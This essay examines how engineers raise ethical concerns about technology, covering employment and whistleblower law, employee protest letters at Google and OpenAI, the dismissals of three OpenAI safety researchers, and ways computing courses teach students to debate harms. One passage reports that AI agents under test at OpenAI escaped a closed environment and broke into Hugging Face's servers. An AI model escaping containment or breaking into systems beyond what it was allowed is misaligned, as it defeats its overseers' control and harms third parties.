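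*Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) discusses Microsoft's decision to lay off one of its AI ethics teams. The company defended the decision by saying that such staff now worked inside its product teams. An ethicist who works alongside engineers would probably hear about a problem sooner than a central committee would. But if she reports to the product manager, she depends, as the engineers do, on the person whose launch she might delay.

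Gogoll argues that no single measure can close the gap, because training, review boards, reporting channels and workshops each deal with at most one of the three barriers. This is true if any one barrier is enough to stop every concern, but may be too pessimistic otherwise. If half of the concerns that reach each barrier get past it, only one in eight reaches a decision. Removing one barrier completely would double that to one in four, and removing two would raise it to one in two.

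## What happens to engineers who take the debate outside the company?

An engineer whose company doesn't act on her concern can still raise it outside, where engineers from other firms can reply and the public can follow the debate. Suppose the camera engineer posts three messages on an open forum. In the first, she argues that shops shouldn't use face recognition at all. In the second, she gives her company's unpublished error rates for dark-skinned faces, and in the third, she names the supermarket chain that ordered the system. The first message reveals nothing secret, but in most of the United States her employer could legally fire her for any of the three.

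### What an engineer has agreed to

Technology companies usually ask new staff to sign a confidentiality agreement, which forbids them to reveal non-public information they learn at work, even after they leave. A broad agreement covers the error rates and the customer's name. Trade-secret law applies even to people who haven't signed an agreement. It protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, provided the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The matching code would easily qualify as a trade secret and the error rates might, but an opinion about shops can't.

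Companies often ask departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, in return for severance pay. Such an agreement could rule out even true criticism.

Company researchers typically also need permission to publish. The company has good reasons to check a paper, since it might reveal an invention before anyone has applied for a patent, or contain a customer's data. But a manager with the power to block papers can also block one for making a product look bad, and outsiders may never learn that it existed.

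An engineer who has signed none of these agreements still has little protection for her opinions. The free speech clause in the US Constitution restrains the government, not private employers, and most American employers can dismiss people for any reason that no law forbids. Labour law protects workers who act together over pay and conditions, but it usually doesn't protect criticism of a product. During a contract dispute in 1949, technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, handed out leaflets that attacked its programmes without mentioning the dispute. The station dismissed ten of them, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals.

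A few states give employees more protection. Connecticut lets private employees sue if their employer punishes them for speaking on matters of public concern, unless the speech substantially interferes with their work or working relationships. California bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities, which might protect an engineer who campaigns for a law against face recognition in shops.

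### Why whistleblower law rarely covers an opinion

Whistleblower laws make exceptions to these rules, mostly for people who report illegal conduct to someone in authority. If the camera company has lied to a regulator, an official can compare its statement with the evidence and order it to stop, but the official has no rule to apply when an engineer reports that a lawful camera is a bad idea. Protecting such reports could also let an employee who expects to be fired for poor work shield himself by denouncing the product.

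Some laws also protect reports of serious dangers that break no rule, but they still tend to limit who can receive those reports. American trade-secret law similarly lets an engineer disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't let her post the secret on a forum. An engineer who wants a public debate therefore usually has to rely on her employer's tolerance or the support of enough colleagues.

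### Google and the Pentagon

The best-known success for colleagues acting together came in 2018. Google had agreed to help with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects such as vehicles in drone footage. Many employees learned of the work only from internal posts and press reports early that year.

Google employees wrote to the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the project and adopt a public policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". More than 3,000 employees had signed when *The New York Times* reported on the letter in April, and about 4,000 eventually did. About a dozen resigned. Google replied that its software only flagged images for people to review and was not for offensive use. The protesters had anticipated this answer, and thought that once the military had the technology, it could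 easily use it to help with attacks.

In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. It also published principles for AI that ruled out weapons, though it said it would keep working with the military in other ways. Google had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, but leaked emails showed that managers hoped for much more.

The staff got most of what they had asked of Google, but other contractors continued Project Maven, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build weapons. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes in which people made explicit demands of those who build or use AI, and concludes that success was often partial, reversible or limited in scope. Because the sample consists of well-documented, high-impact cases, it can't show how often such protests succeed.

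One of their other cases is a 2021 boycott by staff opposed to Project Nimbus, Google's cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Google kept the contract. In April 2024, after protesters held sit-ins at its offices, it dismissed about 50 employees, saying they had disrupted work, which some of them denied. The two cases suggest that a company's retreat in one dispute gives little protection to the people in the next. They don't prove that Google had become less tolerant of criticism, because occupying an office is more disruptive than signing a letter.

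### The paper that Google wanted withdrawn

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led a Google team on the ethics of AI, wrote a paper with colleagues inside and outside the company about the risks of large language models, which Google was itself building. The paper discussed the models' energy use, the prejudices in the web pages that developers train them on, and how readily people believe that a fluent program understands what it writes.

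Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, said that the paper went to internal review only a day before its deadline and ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru asked who had made these criticisms and said that if Google did not meet her conditions for staying, she would agree on a date to leave. She also sent an internal group an angry email about the company's treatment of women and minorities. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says that she did not resign and that Google fired her.

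Nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 outside supporters signed a protest letter asking Google to explain who had decided to reject the paper and why, and to commit to research integrity and academic freedom. Pichai apologised that Gebru's departure had led some employees to question their place at Google, and promised a review. In February 2021 the company changed its procedures for approving research and handling departures. That month it also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, who had been searching her own emails for evidence about Gebru's treatment. Google said Mitchell had moved confidential files out of the company.

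Dean's criticism of the paper may have been partly fair, but missing references are a common fault, and conference reviewers can ask authors to add them. A conference accepted this paper and published it in March 2021. The dispute also brought it far more readers than it would otherwise have had. Less prominent researchers can't count on that, and some had already received similar instructions. In December 2020, Reuters reported that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics", and that a manager had told the researchers who wrote another paper to "take great care to strike a positive tone".

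### A lifelong promise not to criticise

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. If they refused, they risked losing shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the choice that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher with nearly $2 million in shares, faced when he left in 2024. He refused to sign. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements that May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed by them. The company said it would not take back anyone's earned shares, and released most former employees from the agreements.

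In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter to advanced AI companies. Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that current and former employees were among the few people who could hold these companies accountable, and that confidentiality agreements kept them from doing so. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

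- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that employees have earned;
- to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to support "a culture of open criticism", in which employees can also raise concerns with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

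The third principle is a direct proposal for public debate among engineers. It would protect the camera engineer's first message without requiring her to show that anyone has broken the law. The fourth is more controversial, but the signers accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists, and should avoid revealing more than necessary. They didn't say who would decide whether a process was adequate, which is probably the first thing a company and a dismissed employee would argue about.

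Five of the 13 signers still worked for an AI company, and four of them, all at OpenAI, stayed anonymous. An OpenAI spokesperson agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI, Google and Anthropic workers are asking AI companies for more*, but this did not commit the company to any of the four principles. OpenAI had already dropped its threat to people's shares. California has since required the largest AI developers to set up an anonymous internal process, which is a weaker version of the second principle.

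### A thousand signatures for a slower pace

On 28 July 2026, a group of 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a much milder letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that its abilities could then grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately setting the pace of AI development. The signers were asking for the means to slow down later if necessary, though some headlines described the letter as a call for a slowdown.

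A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More employees signed in the following days, bringing the total to 1,324, according to Willison's weblog. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes an estimate that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The estimate is rough because it uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, and it includes people whose jobs have little to do with research.

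Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Meta declined to comment, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Meta's chief scientist signed the letter, but on the day it came out the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, criticised rival laboratories for talking so much about doom.

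The signers disagreed about what should happen next. One OpenAI employee wrote that he opposed stopping and would fight a permanent pause, while his colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. The letter's wording allowed both to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, complained that its vagueness hid how dangerous many signers believe the technology to be. A letter with a thousand signers can show that a worry is common, but it gives them little room to argue out their differences.

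The request went to a government that had been sceptical of AI rules. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still described consensus as hard to reach and President Trump as opposed to regulation.

A resignation that month may have had a more immediate effect in Congress. A researcher named Coxon left Anthropic and posted a letter about AI escaping human control. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), the letter had more than 100 million views within days and brought three senators with very different views of AI together behind one bill. However, Coxon had already given up his job, and the July letter had made such a response more likely.

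### Whose interests do the letters serve?

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, answered the signers of *Pacing the Frontier*: "It is their company. They could just stop." The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports his remark and a common suspicion that big laboratories want rules to keep smaller competitors out. Scott (2026) similarly argues in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that if the government manages the most advanced AI, the few companies that build it could become indispensable for defining its dangers and writing the rules.

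The suspicion is reasonable, because the letter didn't ask the companies to give up anything immediately, and an employee takes little risk by signing something that the chief executive has also signed. Companies also favour certain ways of describing harm. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examined 424 articles on OpenAI's website and found a form of the word "ethics" in 16 of them, while "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. A debate about safety may leave out jobs or surveillance, which people outside the companies might have put first, though word counts can't establish a motive.

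The signers reply to Sinofsky that if one company stops alone, a rival takes its place and the danger remains. Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that no single developer was willing to stop, so "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". This explains why the signers went to the government, though it doesn't excuse companies from doing what they can in the meantime. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and later joined another laboratory, said when he signed that he would like the companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily.

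Whether regulation protects large companies depends on what the rules require. California's law on advanced AI puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it burdens incumbents more than small newcomers. The critics would have a better case against a licence that only a rich company could afford.

Employee letters don't always suit employers, either. The Maven protesters wanted Google to turn down money, and the *Right to Warn* signers wanted companies to give up a means of silencing people. Even in July 2026, many signers were cautious. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the original list, includes 267 anonymous signers, nearly a quarter of the total. Some may have feared strangers on the internet more than their managers. Scott's concern about who defines the dangers is harder to answer, because people who build a technology will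 naturally describe the risks they see in their own work.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, for which OpenAI had brought in METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

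OpenAI told *The Wall Street Journal* that the three had mishandled sensitive information. On 8 October they published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied leaking information to the press about a new kind of model that would be harder to monitor, and said that they had acted within the company's working norms. Each also gave an account of the events behind the dismissal:

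- Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. He answered that OpenAI had employed him to deal with METR.
- According to Wang, the company blamed her for opening an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, and had reported the mistake within minutes.
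- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

They feared that colleagues would now be afraid to speak. Dent (2026) also reports this "chilling" effect in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside auditors a place inside the company, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

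OpenAI answered the next day that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

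Outsiders can't tell who is right. Both accounts could be largely true, if Korbak told METR more than a policy allowed and believed that his job required it. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and the privacy of former staff is a respectable reason for not publishing the details. But the researchers wrote that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the investigation, and colleagues who can't find out what was allowed will probably share much less than the rules permit, whatever the company intended. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

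Sayidali and colleagues describe similar uncertainty about why OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

### The law in December 2026

Lawmakers in California, Brussels and Washington have responded to concerns about employees of AI companies who want to report dangers. But none of the measures in the table gives general protection to an engineer who publicly argues that a lawful product is harmful.

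| Law or proposal | What a protected report must concern | Who may receive it | Does it cover public argument about a lawful product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | A suspected breach of the law | A public authority, or someone at the company who can deal with it | No |
| California's SB 53 | A catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 itself | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people at the company | No |
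| The EU's Whistleblower Directive, applied to AI | A breach of EU rules, or conduct that defeats their purpose | The company or an authority, and in some cases the public | Only if the product defeats the purpose of a rule |
| The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US bill | A breach of federal law, a security flaw, or a serious danger from AI | Federal agencies, Congress, or certain people at the company | No |

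SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train AI models with very large amounts of computing power, so it wouldn't help anyone at the camera company. It protects some warnings from employees who assess or manage the risk of serious AI incidents, even if nobody has broken the law. According to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, the danger must be that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, because a model helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

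An employee can rarely calculate whether a new kind of accident might hurt 49 people or 51. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* predicts that this uncertainty will discourage people from reporting. It also points out that the law excludes contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models, and that the state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating. Employees can also sue for damages, which may deter a large company more than the fine.

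The law makes such a lawsuit easier to win. According to the text at FindLaw, an employee must first show that a protected report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge asked to block a dismissal temporarily must also consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees out of using their rights, the effect the three OpenAI researchers described. But the researchers' dispute is largely about conversations with outside organisations, and METR isn't among those who may receive a protected report.

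The European Union's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors and former employees as well as staff, and an engineer may report a breach straight to an authority. She may go public if she has reported the breach to an authority and nobody has taken appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. The directive offers more protection than American law, but it still requires a breach, and some of the AI Act's duties haven't started yet.

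European privacy law gives the camera engineer a better chance. In 2021 Spain's data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million for scanning every customer's face to find people courts had banned from its shops. An engineer in Spain who reported a similar system would be reporting a suspected breach of the law, while one in an American state with no law on facial data might only be expressing an opinion.

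Senators from both American parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover contractors, and a danger would not need to involve 50 victims to count as serious. In August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen the proposals before it, and in early December the main federal bills on advanced AI had not become law. If the whistleblower bill passed in its original form, an engineer could safely report a danger to a member of Congress, but she would still risk her job by explaining it to other engineers on a public forum.

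## How do computing courses teach students to debate harms?

Engineers who publicly criticise a lawful product have little legal protection, but students can practise such arguments before they have an employer who might object. Several teachers have published their methods in enough detail for others to copy. Some hold a formal debate or assign a short story about a dilemma. At Harvard, philosophers helped teach the technical courses.

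### Two teams and a motion

In an Oxford-style debate, two teams argue for and against a fixed statement, the motion, and the audience votes on the winner. Social science teachers know the format well, but Niemiec (2022), in *Oxford-style Debates in Telecommunication and Computer Science Education*, found it almost unknown in computing. Niemiec, who teaches at AGH University in Kraków, has used it in a seminar for master's students, with rules like these:

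- Each team has four speakers, and the teams sit facing each other.
- A supporter of the motion speaks first, the teams alternate, and an opponent speaks last. Each speech usually lasts five minutes.
- The first speaker on each team defines the key words and gives the team's main argument. The second adds evidence, the third attacks the other team's arguments, and the fourth sums up.
- Members of the other team may interrupt with a question or a fact, usually no more than twice per speech.
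- A chair, normally the teacher, keeps order and stops personal attacks.
- After the vote, each speaker gets individual feedback, which Niemiec considers far more important than the result.

The speeches take 40 minutes, so the debate fits into a 90-minute class. Niemiec advises announcing the motion at least a few days ahead and assigning students to teams at random. The motion should be short, topical and clear, and students should be able to find a similar number of arguments on each side. Motions from the seminar include "Universities should not teach students about hacking techniques" and one that police should be able to read citizens' confidential messages.

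A class could also debate whether shops should stop using face recognition to look for suspected thieves. The first speaker would have to say whether "suspected" includes people a court has banned from the shop. Much of the debate would depend on that definition, because the argument for the cameras is strongest when they are used to look for banned offenders.

In anonymous surveys of Niemiec's students between 2020 and 2022, 80 percent agreed that debates help people become better IT engineers, and the students rated the debates 9 out of 10 as a teaching tool. They thought debates suited master's students better than undergraduates, who know less about the technology.

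Assigning teams at random also protects students, because someone who defends the cameras may just have drawn that side, and classmates can't hold it against her. But an Oxford-style debate differs from deliberation, because a speaker who changes her mind halfway through lets her team down. A teacher can partly make up for this after the vote by asking each speaker which opposing argument was hardest to answer.

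### Cases that end in questions

The German Informatics Society's ethics group has published short fictional cases since August 2009 in a column called Gewissensbits ("bits of conscience"), a pun on the German word for pangs of conscience. The column's website lists about 90 cases, from one on biometrics to "Gut gemeint" ("Well meant") in July 2026.

A case ends before the characters have decided what to do. In one from October 2020, Matthias works at a public health office during the pandemic. Laboratories send test results by fax, and the office computer saves thousands of them a day under the same name, "Telefax.pdf", so somebody has to open and rename every file. His partner Melanie, a software engineer, offers to buy a modern fax machine and set it up over the weekend with software that reads and sorts the results. Official approval would take at least six months. The case ends with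 Matthias unsure, followed by questions such as whether a sorting mistake by the software would differ morally from one by a clerk.

*Gewissensbisse*, a 2023 casebook by Class, Coy and colleagues, presents 50 of these stories without answers. They argue that there is no algorithm for an ethical problem and that people only work out what is right by discussing it, so an answer key would defeat the purpose. They still take human dignity as a fixed starting point and say that immoral behaviour obviously exists, so they don't conclude that every answer is equally good.

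Class and colleagues' lesson plan for schools takes at least 90 minutes, and they recommend something similar for universities. The teacher spends up to 15 minutes on ethics in computing. Groups of three to five students then read a case for 15 to 20 minutes, discuss it for about 30, and make a poster that sketches a possible solution. Each group presents its poster in about five minutes. Class and colleagues have repeatedly seen students start out certain that the case has an easy solution, then discover that others in their group have a completely different easy solution in mind.

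Debora Weber-Wulff, one of the editors, used the cases in a software engineering course in Berlin in the winter of 2023/24. Weber-Wulff put students into random groups of four or five and asked each group to draw a picture of the dilemma (*Lab 1*, 2023). The groups didn't have to agree, but if they disagreed, their two- to three-page report had to reflect all sides. Each student also had to write what, "if anything", they had learned.

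### Speaking for someone else

Class and colleagues also suggest role-play. The teacher assigns each group of students a character from a case, and the group discusses the problem only from that character's point of view. The groups present their views, and then the whole class discusses them.

Most Gewissensbits characters work with computers, so a teacher who wants to include the people a system affects will often have to add roles. But students may invent what these people think. A student who has never worked in a shop might play a shop guard as a bully, when a real guard might mainly want to get home unhurt.

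Interviews can help students learn to debate harms. *Socially Responsible Computing in an Introductory Course* (Gautam, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a beginners' programming class at San Francisco State University. Students had to judge whether the university's first-come, first-served system for campus housing was fair, ask other people what should count in assigning housing, and then write a program that followed their own rule. One student spent hours stopping passers-by and got 11 of them to answer.

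The teachers kept returning to four questions, which would also work well as preparation for a role-play:

- Who has access to the system, and who is ignored?
- Whose data does it collect?
- Who benefits most?
- Who decides which problems need solving?

### A session on an automatic weapon

"Assistenzsystem als Killbot?", which Constanze Kurz and Weber-Wulff published in February 2018, suits role-play because its three engineers disagree. Ansgar has just taken his first full-time job, at an arms company that makes armoured vehicles with defensive guns, and hopes to pay off his student debts quickly. He and two older colleagues, Sabine and Ingo, have written software that tells soldiers what the vehicle's sensors have picked up. The system is especially useful at night, when it sees far better than people do, but a soldier still decides whether to shoot.

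Management now wants the software to fire the gun itself whenever it recognises a specified target with very high confidence and calculates that the target is neither a civilian nor an animal. Sabine refuses to work on this and asks to move to the company's civilian division. Ingo thinks the software might protect more civilians than a soldier would, but wants research and discussion about when it may fire. Ansgar finds his colleagues old-fashioned because he thinks software will soon make countless such decisions anyway.

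With 20 students, a teacher could form five groups of four. Three groups play the engineers. The fourth plays a soldier who travels in the vehicle, and the fifth plays a farmer who lives where it patrols. A 90-minute session might run like this:

1. The teacher introduces the case and the roles (10 minutes).
2. Everyone reads the case, without its closing questions (10 minutes).
3. Each group prepares its best argument (15 minutes).
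4. Each group speaks for three minutes without interruption (15 minutes).
5. In a second round, a group must answer somebody else's argument before it may repeat its own (30 minutes).
6. Students drop their roles and write down what they would do themselves, and which argument they found hardest to answer (10 minutes).

The case gives the characters' positions, but students have to work out most of the reasoning. Ingo's group can start from what already happens at night:

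1. The soldier can't see the target well, so she relies on the software to tell her what it is.
2. She may have only seconds to decide, and may be tired or frightened.
3. When she overrules the software, she will therefore often be wrong.
4. If the software alone makes fewer fatal mistakes than the soldier and the software together, letting it fire will save lives.

Suppose the vehicles meet 1,000 civilian cars at night. If soldiers with the display would shoot at five of them and the software alone would shoot at one, the new design saves the people in four cars. Sabine's group then has to explain why a human should fire the weapon when those people would die as a result.

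Sabine's best reply is to accept these numbers and argue that recognising a target is only part of deciding to shoot. Under the new specification, the software would fire on a correctly identified enemy truck even if its crew were trying to surrender. A soldier can wait because something looks odd. The enemy will also adapt once it knows that the vehicle fires by itself, perhaps by making its own trucks look civilian. And a flaw in the software would be in every vehicle the company sells, whereas tired soldiers make different mistakes from one another.

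After the first round, the class has heard two good arguments and is probably at a stalemate. The second round can break the stalemate because the groups have to deal with details. The soldier's group might say that she wants automatic fire against an incoming rocket, which arrives too fast for anyone to react, but not against a truck that she can watch for a minute. The class can then discuss which targets the software may fire at, instead of arguing about automatic weapons in general. Sabine's group might accept the exception for rockets. Or it might object that once the software can fire the gun, management can add trucks with only a small change.

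Sabine's group can also ask Ingo's group how anyone would check his numbers. Ingo's group might propose a year of silent trials, in which soldiers keep making the decisions while the software records when it would have fired. That would be a useful test, but the records wouldn't show who was inside every car, and few crews might try to surrender in a year.

The farmer's group could ask whom she should blame if the vehicle destroys her brother's tractor with him in it. No soldier fired, and each engineer can say they wrote only part of the software. Ingo's group might suggest requiring a named officer to switch on automatic fire for a limited area and time, and to take responsibility for what happens.

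Ansgar's group has a weak argument in the first round, because even if others will build such systems, that doesn't mean he should. In the second round, the group can point out that if Sabine leaves and Ingo hesitates, the least experienced of the three will finish the most dangerous part alone. Sabine's refusal would keep her out of the work but might make the weapon worse. Students who agreed with her may now want her to try something else before leaving, such as asking Ingo to join her in giving management written conditions.

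### A philosopher in the machine-learning course

Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme was meant for times when students are thinking about something else, unlike the killbot session, where they know from the start that they are supposed to think about ethics. *Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2018) describes the programme's pilot, which reached 14 computer science courses between early 2017 and spring 2018.

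Harvard already had two computing courses that covered a lot of ethics, each with 140 to 150 applicants for at most 36 places. The teachers noticed that even students who were serious about ethics quickly stopped thinking about it when they were absorbed in a technical design task. Grosz and colleagues concluded that a single separate course wouldn't be enough. They wanted students to meet ethical questions repeatedly in ordinary technical courses, until asking them became a habit.

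In the pilot, each course had a teaching assistant from the philosophy department, either an advanced doctoral student or a postdoctoral researcher, who knew ethics well. The assistant and the professor looked for a technical topic in the course that raised an ethical problem. The assistant then prepared and led one or two class sessions on it and set an assignment.

In a machine-learning course, for example, the assistant introduced two theories of discrimination. Under the first, an employer discriminates by treating people differently because of a trait such as race; under the second, an employer can also discriminate by using a neutral rule that keeps a disadvantaged group down. Students applied both theories to a company whose hiring method had a sound business reason but produced results that tracked applicants' race.

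The session then turned to a mathematical result. If two groups differ in how many of their members meet a standard, a tool that sometimes makes mistakes can't satisfy several reasonable definitions of fairness at once. Here is a simple example, with invented numbers for a tool that recommends job applicants:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would do the job well | 60 | 30 |
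| Recommended by the tool | 50 | 25 |
| Recommended and would do well | 40 | 20 |
| Share of recommended people who would do well | 80% | 80% |
| Share of good applicants the tool finds | 67% | 67% |
| Share of unsuitable applicants it recommends | 25% (10 of 40) | 7% (5 of 70) |

The tool looks fair by the first two percentages, but an unsuitable applicant from group A is more than three times as likely to get a recommendation as one from group B. A programmer could make the percentages in the last row equal, but only by making those in another row unequal. Students can calculate all this, but they have to argue about which kind of unfairness is worse. Their assignment was to design a fairer hiring algorithm and defend their choices.

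Grosz and colleagues found that the professor's attendance at the session matters, as does counting the assignment towards the grade, even slightly. Otherwise students may see the ethics as optional. One assistant could cover three or four courses a term, so a rich university with many doctoral students in philosophy can afford the method, but a small college would have to hire someone. Students might also leave ethics to the visiting philosopher, as staff at some companies leave it to the ethics team.

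### From the classroom to the public

Only students and teachers take part in these sessions. Connolly wants computing academics to argue before a wider audience as well. He borrows the idea from the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who in 2004 urged his profession to join public discussion about what society could be. Connolly's "public computing intellectual" criticises the field from inside, explains that criticism to outsiders, and sides with those who have the least power.

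One of his examples is Joy Buolamwini. As a master's student at MIT, she co-wrote a study showing that commercial software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. She started the Algorithmic Justice League, spoke at hearings in Congress, and supported New York tenants fighting their landlords' demands for data. Another example is her co-author Timnit Gebru, who later lost her job at Google in the dispute over her paper on language models.

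Connolly acknowledges that some of these people have lost a good deal by speaking out. Promotion committees may also give researchers no credit for a podcast or a newspaper article, which is a particular problem early in their careers. He wants universities to count such work. For teachers who would rather not be public figures, he proposes an "(almost) public" role in which they speak up in the lecture hall for the people computing harms.

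Many computing programmes send students to a philosophy department for ethics. Connolly would also replace that course with one on social theory, which examines who holds power and how they keep it. In the killbot case, such a course might spend less time on whether Sabine is right to refuse and more on who buys the vehicles and where they will patrol.

Public intellectuals can easily end up talking to an audience that never answers. Connolly says that he wants a dialogue in which academics also learn from the public, and that lasting change needs a "collective intellectual" of students and teachers rather than a few famous names. Class, Ullrich and Trinitis (2022), in *Gewissensbits*, invite readers to comment on the German cases online, so students could post their arguments where working engineers might reply. They would have to wait to discuss a new case, though. In 2022 a reader complained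 that he couldn't find the latest one on the site, and Weber-Wulff replied that each case went online only after the next one had appeared in print.

### Marking an argument

A teacher can't mark students on whether Sabine was right, and it's hard to tell from an essay whether the student has thought about her. For *This Applies to the Real World* (2023), Jarzemsky, Paup and Fiesler held focus groups with 16 students at an American university about a new programming assignment that ended with a written reflection. Some said they would treat the reflection as a "grade bump", meaning easy marks. One had completed ethics work in an economics course without having to reason deeply.

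Teachers can mark the reasoning instead of the conclusion. An essay on the killbot case could earn marks for getting the facts right, stating the best objection to its own view, answering that objection, and saying what evidence would change the student's mind. Two students could reach opposite conclusions and both get full marks, but a student who assumed that soldiers never make mistakes would lose some.

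This still favours students who write well, and those who let software write for them. Connolly noted in 2024 that ChatGPT could already produce a standard five-paragraph essay with no effort from the student. A teacher learns more from the second round of a discussion, when a student has to answer an objection a classmate has just raised. But a teacher can't listen properly to five groups at once, and shy students may reason well but say little.

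### Teachers without training

Few computing teachers have studied ethics. In *Incorporating Ethics in Computing Courses*, Smith, Payne and colleagues (2023) surveyed 138 computing teachers, nearly all in the United States. Two thirds felt confident that they could include ethics in their teaching. But the survey may have attracted teachers who already cared about the subject, and their confidence doesn't show that they can teach it well. One respondent thought ethics belonged in computing classes but worried that colleagues would "do it poorly".

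Time was a more common worry, with 68 percent agreeing that including ethics takes a lot of it. Someone who teaches algorithms may have to drop a topic to make room. Ready-made material helps with both problems, and teachers who already included ethics most often named online resources as their most useful support. A teacher using a Gewissensbits case needs to keep the discussion going but doesn't have to know the answer. It's harder to notice when a student has made a bad argument that sounds good, and a philosopher in the room is most useful for that.

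### Wanted answers and false balance

Students usually know what their teacher would like to hear. In Jarzemsky and colleagues' focus groups, one student feared that classmates would side with the majority instead of speaking their minds, and another asked teachers to let students think for themselves rather than try to influence their opinions. Connolly's proposal makes it harder for students to speak honestly, because the lecturer who openly takes sides also grades them. He distinguishes between showing students why it matters to take a stand and telling them which stand to take, but a student who needs a good mark may not trust the lecturer to keep the two separate.

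Filmwerk, a German distributor of educational films, offers a simple remedy in a school guide on another subject. After a short discussion, the class votes openly on what one should do in a situation, then secretly on what each student would do. Suppose 17 of 20 students say openly that an engineer in Ansgar's position should refuse to work on the weapon, but only nine write on a slip of paper that they would refuse. The teacher can ask what might explain the gap without asking anyone to admit that their two votes differed. Students may mention Ansgar's debts, or say that they had only repeated what sounded right.

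A whole class can also lean one way without any pressure from the teacher. Jarzemsky and colleagues tested an assignment in which students wrote a program to delete every mention of dogs from a social network for cats. The students quickly connected this with censorship on real networks but rarely mentioned the opposite failure, when a filter lets a harmful post through. One student suggested adding dogs who spread false information about a vet to keep cats from getting treatment.

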